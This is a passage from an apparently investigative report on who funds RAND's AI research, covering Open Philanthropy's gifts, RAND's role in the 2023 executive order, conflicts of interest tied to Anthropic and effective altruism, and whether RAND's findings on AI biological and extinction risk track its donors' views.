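OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list as clients or donors. Smaller payments would not appear on it, nor would a gift from an AI company's founder or employee through a donor-advised fund. The list includes several managers of such funds, such as Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable.

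Private companies as a whole provide little of RAND's budget. They paid $2.9 million in fiscal 2025, or 0.6% of the $469.7 million in RAND's income breakdown, which excludes subcontracts and RAND-initiated research. Non-US governments and international nongovernmental organizations together paid $11.8 million. *How We're Funded* states no rule against taking money from AI companies, so the small amounts may reflect RAND's current practice more than a firm policy.

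Canary also depends on these companies for access, because testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation. A company could refuse access to its next model after an unwelcome result, even if it isn't paying for the tests. The Audacious Project says the Canary team has already evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't mention whether the companies paid. It also describes both RAND and METR as independent of commercial pressure, though it funds the project and so is hardly a neutral judge.

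### How concentrated is the money?

Known funding for RAND's AI work since 2023 from Open Philanthropy, the Audacious Project and Tallinn totals about $64 million. Open Philanthropy gave about two-thirds of it. If Open Philanthropy's Canary gift is part of the Audacious award, the total falls to $54 million and its share rises to more than three-quarters. Its true share could be lower, since other donors have not published how much they gave, but no other donor is known to have given nearly as much.

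RAND's contributions almost tripled in fiscal 2025, while Open Philanthropy's known AI gifts fell by about half, from $24 million in fiscal 2024 to $12.5 million. Most of the increase must have come from other donors, gifts for other subjects or unannounced gifts.

According to RAND's accounts, one donor owed roughly $35 million on a pledge at the end of fiscal 2025, about two-thirds of all unpaid pledges. A year earlier, the two largest donors together owed about $16 million. RAND does not name the $35 million donor or state the purpose of the pledge, which may have nothing to do with AI.

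RAND as a whole could manage the loss of the pledge, which equals about 6% of one year's revenue. RAND expected only half of all pledged money to arrive within a year and the rest over the following four years. Losing the pledge would cost RAND much less than losing a major federal sponsor, but it would do more damage to a program that relied on it.

The balance of gifts restricted to global and emerging risks also more than doubled in fiscal 2025, to $18.6 million. That balance consists of unused gifts and pledges rather than a year's spending, and it covers all of the division's subjects. It may leave out much of the discretionary money, because a gift that Matheny can spend on anything would normally count as general support even if he spends it all on AI.

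## Does the money compromise RAND's independence on AI?

A funder can influence research by choosing which questions to pay for or by helping determine who does the work and whom they know. It can also press for different findings or try to stop a study from coming out. RAND's AI donors have clearly affected its choice of topics and probably its hiring. There is no public evidence that a donor has changed a finding or blocked the release of an AI study.

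### RAND's part in the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety tests. In mid-December, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND staff had helped draft the order and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

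RAND accepts that it contributed, but it and its critics disagree about how much. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the critics' case in a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's report that a senior RAND information scientist and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a recommendation can take the form of draft text.

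Cruz also argued that the order adopted all six recommendations RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. That suggests RAND's ideas were influential, but it also means they were public six weeks before Biden signed the order. Some of the ideas also had other backers. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's Meselson Center, pointed out that months before RAND's report on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on the subject.

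Nevo complained that Politico's article had a "conspiratorial tone" and said that advising policymakers was simply RAND's job. RAND later said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*.

Open Philanthropy's October 2023 gift came too late to pay for much of the work on the order, but its April gift could have helped fund it. Open Philanthropy said that Matheny would use the April gift partly for research that policymakers needed "to make wise decisions" about emerging technology, so influencing policy was an open purpose of the money. But Open Philanthropy left the spending to Matheny, and neither Politico's reporting, as Cruz recounts it, nor Cruz's letter shows that it asked for any particular provision.

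Cruz thought the order would protect established AI companies by discouraging new competitors. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But the order's main reporting threshold was so high that it would have applied first to the biggest developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much about its effect on competition.

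### The planned award from NIST

A separate argument concerned federal money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the government, was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. On December 14, 2023, six House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST's director about those plans. Politico's story about the executive order came out a day or two later, so it could not have prompted the letter.

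The members worried that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and had not received enough expert criticism, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would award the money and said scientific merit and transparency had to come first.

None of the passages Nextgov quotes mentions RAND. The connection comes from Politico, which reported that the members were particularly concerned about a planned research partnership between NIST and RAND and criticized NIST for not announcing a competition for the grants. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* repeated that account in February 2024. The members' complaint about NIST's process and the quality of the field would have applied even if RAND had no private donors.

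NIST confirmed receiving the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to *America’s Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*, a news story reprinted by AIPressRoom. In February 2024 it was unclear whether the new institute had any money for grants. Later that year NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a center on testing AI systems. No public announcement of an AI safety award to RAND seems to have followed, and it is unclear whether NIST dropped the plan because of the letter, a lack of money or something else.

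### The ties to Anthropic

Matheny was one of the five initial trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an unusual governing body at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The trust can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. When Anthropic announced the details in September 2023, the trust was due to choose a majority of the board within four years.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls the trustees "financially disinterested", so Matheny did not stand to profit from the company's success. But he had a different kind of conflict, because he helped oversee an AI developer while running an organization that was advising the government on rules for AI developers.

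Matheny's term ended on December 31, 2023, according to VentureBeat. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, says he left because of a potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one. Anthropic has since said he left to preempt conflicts with RAND's policy work. His departure removed the problem from 2024 on, but he was still a trustee when RAND advised on the executive order. Cruz's letter described him as a current trustee nine months after he had left.

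Dustin Moskovitz, whose Good Ventures is among the donors, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended at least three of the discretionary gifts to RAND. He was also on Anthropic's board until May 2024.

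| Tie to Anthropic | Dates | Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny as a trustee | By September 2023 until December 2023 | October 2023, and probably April 2023 |
| Muehlhauser as a director | Until May 2024 | April 2024, and probably both 2023 gifts |
| Moskovitz as an investor | Early 2021 until 2025 | All five gifts in 2023 and 2024 |

Matheny was probably a trustee at the time of the April 2023 gift. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a term that ended in December would have begun around January.

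These overlaps don't show that anyone used RAND to help Anthropic. Moskovitz's possible gain from a RAND gift was remote, because RAND's work would first have had to change policy in a way that raised Anthropic's value. Since transferring his stake, he can no longer profit personally, but his charity still benefits if the stake becomes more valuable. The conflict is more direct for Canary, whose team has tested Anthropic's models, because an alarming result could hurt the company.

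Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owns Open Philanthropy, and most of its money has come from Moskovitz and Tuna, so Cruz was wrong to call it the companies' "charitable arm". Its links to them are still close enough to deserve disclosure.

### Who does the work

Many of the people in this dispute know one another through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Some of its members think the risk of an AI catastrophe is one of the world's most important problems. Open Philanthropy has been one of the movement's main funders.

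In 2023 RAND published a report on protecting model weights, partly funded by gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy. VentureBeat found that all five authors, including Matheny and Nevo, had strong connections to effective altruism. Nevo replied that this was unsurprising because the movement had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security. Anyone with long experience in the field, he said, had probably dealt with it.

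That is a reasonable explanation for the connections, but researchers from the same small community may still share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. The House members meant something close to this when they called the field self-referential.

Money also affects who enters the field. Open Philanthropy funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with AI expertise in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Matheny was on Horizon's board in September 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Open Philanthropy gifts that Matheny could spend at his discretion also paid for RAND's own technology policy training program.

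In a 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum, Matheny encouraged people in the movement to work in and around government. He said that even "fairly junior positions" in government could have great influence, and he recommended contractors and think tanks as another route. An unnamed former defense official accused him in a 2025 Fox News report of deliberately placing people who shared his fears about AI. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

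The speech supports part of the official's account, but encouraging like-minded people to apply for jobs is different from rejecting others because of their views. There are no public figures on how many of RAND's AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, or whether applicants without such ties are less likely to be hired.

### Critics in 2026

The Washington Examiner wrote about Matheny's network again in April 2026. The story was mostly about his time in the Biden White House, where he hired Benjamin Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, and Open Philanthropy gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan said he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

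These events took place before Matheny joined RAND, so they are weak evidence about RAND's research. But Open Philanthropy had supported his work for years before it gave him discretionary money at RAND. The *Examiner* also noted that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Such a donor doesn't need to give instructions, and the gift can advance the donor's priorities even if the recipient makes every decision.

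In September 2026 the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online criticized RAND on different grounds. Its paper *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objected to outside safety evaluators gaining power over AI companies. It presented METR's collaboration with RAND as a government tie because RAND gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. That figure is about right. But the argument is in some tension with the charge that technology billionaires control RAND, since an organization that depends on one funder usually has some protection from another.

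### Who chooses the questions

RAND acknowledges that its research questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". It says it tries to learn what its sponsors want to know and proceeds accordingly.

This is normal for most contract research. A state government that wants to know whether a school program works will pay for a study of it. The arrangement matters more when a few funders support much of the work in a new field, because they can affect what policymakers hear about.

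Open Philanthropy's gifts helped RAND expand its work on severe risks from AI, such as biological weapons. Critics of that focus argue it draws attention away from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. RAND also studies some of those problems. In April 2024 it published a paper on generative AI's threat to reliable information. Cruz criticized the paper for suggesting rules on content moderation.

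It is hard to know what RAND would have studied without the gifts. Its federal sponsors were already paying for AI research, and interest in the subject grew broadly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But the gifts almost certainly made RAND's program on catastrophic AI risks larger, and probably made it grow sooner.

### RAND's safeguards

RAND says in *Services & Impact* that evidence and expertise drive its findings, "not commercial or partisan interests". To support that claim, it sends studies before publication to reviewers who did not work on them. It also trains staff to recognize conflicts of interest, screens projects for them and requires people to disclose them. Its published studies state who paid for the research.

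Peer review is probably the best protection against a donor who wants a different conclusion, because the researchers would have to defend the change to colleagues. It offers much less protection against a donor's influence on which questions RAND studies. A reviewer can say that an experiment on biological weapons is badly designed, but would not normally say that RAND should have studied discrimination instead.

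The disclosures are less useful for gift-funded work because they often don't name the donor. Matheny's role at Anthropic and Moskovitz's investment in the company were public, but a reader would have had to combine several sources to see how they overlapped with the gifts.

RAND also has a policy of not advocating for specific policies or political outcomes, but this leaves room for a lot of influence. Its researchers make recommendations in reports, testify to Congress and advise officials who are drafting rules, as they did in 2023. The policy is best understood as a ban on campaigning for a result. RAND's defenders would say that research is of little use if nobody acts on it.

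### Do the findings follow the donors' views?

If donors were paying for alarming conclusions, RAND's studies should consistently make AI look dangerous. Three well-known examples point in different directions.

The first tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, helped people plan a biological attack. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published the results in January 2024. Teams of three played the attackers in one of four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts then scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale.

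The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. Plans in both groups were generally poor. The main comparison had only about a dozen teams, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models from 2023, which are long out of date.

In October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his order, the researchers behind the study published a preliminary report saying that language models could offer guidance useful for planning an attack. The more reassuring comparison came out three months later. A critic could say that the worrying report came out when it mattered most. But RAND did publish the full result, even though it weakened the impression left by the earlier report.

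In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reached a much more worrying conclusion in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that earlier safety assessments had overstated how much hands-on experience an attacker would need. They also put questions to three models released in 2024 and judged that the models could guide a user through difficult laboratory work with a virus. They did not have novices try that work, so the paper is weaker evidence about what people could do. It doesn't contradict the 2024 experiment, which used older models and a different method.

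The third example is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published in May 2025. They examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that this would be extremely difficult, partly because people are so numerous and widely spread, but they could not rule it out and did not estimate a probability.

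That is a more cautious view than some people at Open Philanthropy have taken. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher there, estimated in 2021 about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His definition of existential catastrophe included humanity permanently losing control of its future, even if people survived, so someone could accept both his estimate and RAND's doubts about extinction.

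The three studies are good evidence against the crudest accusation, that donors buy predetermined answers, but weaker evidence against subtler pressure. A donor who worries about AI may be glad to learn that current models are not yet dangerous, so publishing a reassuring result need not put future gifts at risk. Three prominent studies are also a small sample, and nobody outside RAND can see drafts that changed or projects it abandoned.

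Mixed findings also cannot rule out that donors influenced the choice of topics. All three studies are about whether AI could contribute to mass death, and even a reassuring answer keeps policymakers' attention on that question. To measure the donors' effect, an outsider would need to know which other studies RAND's researchers proposed but could not get funded.
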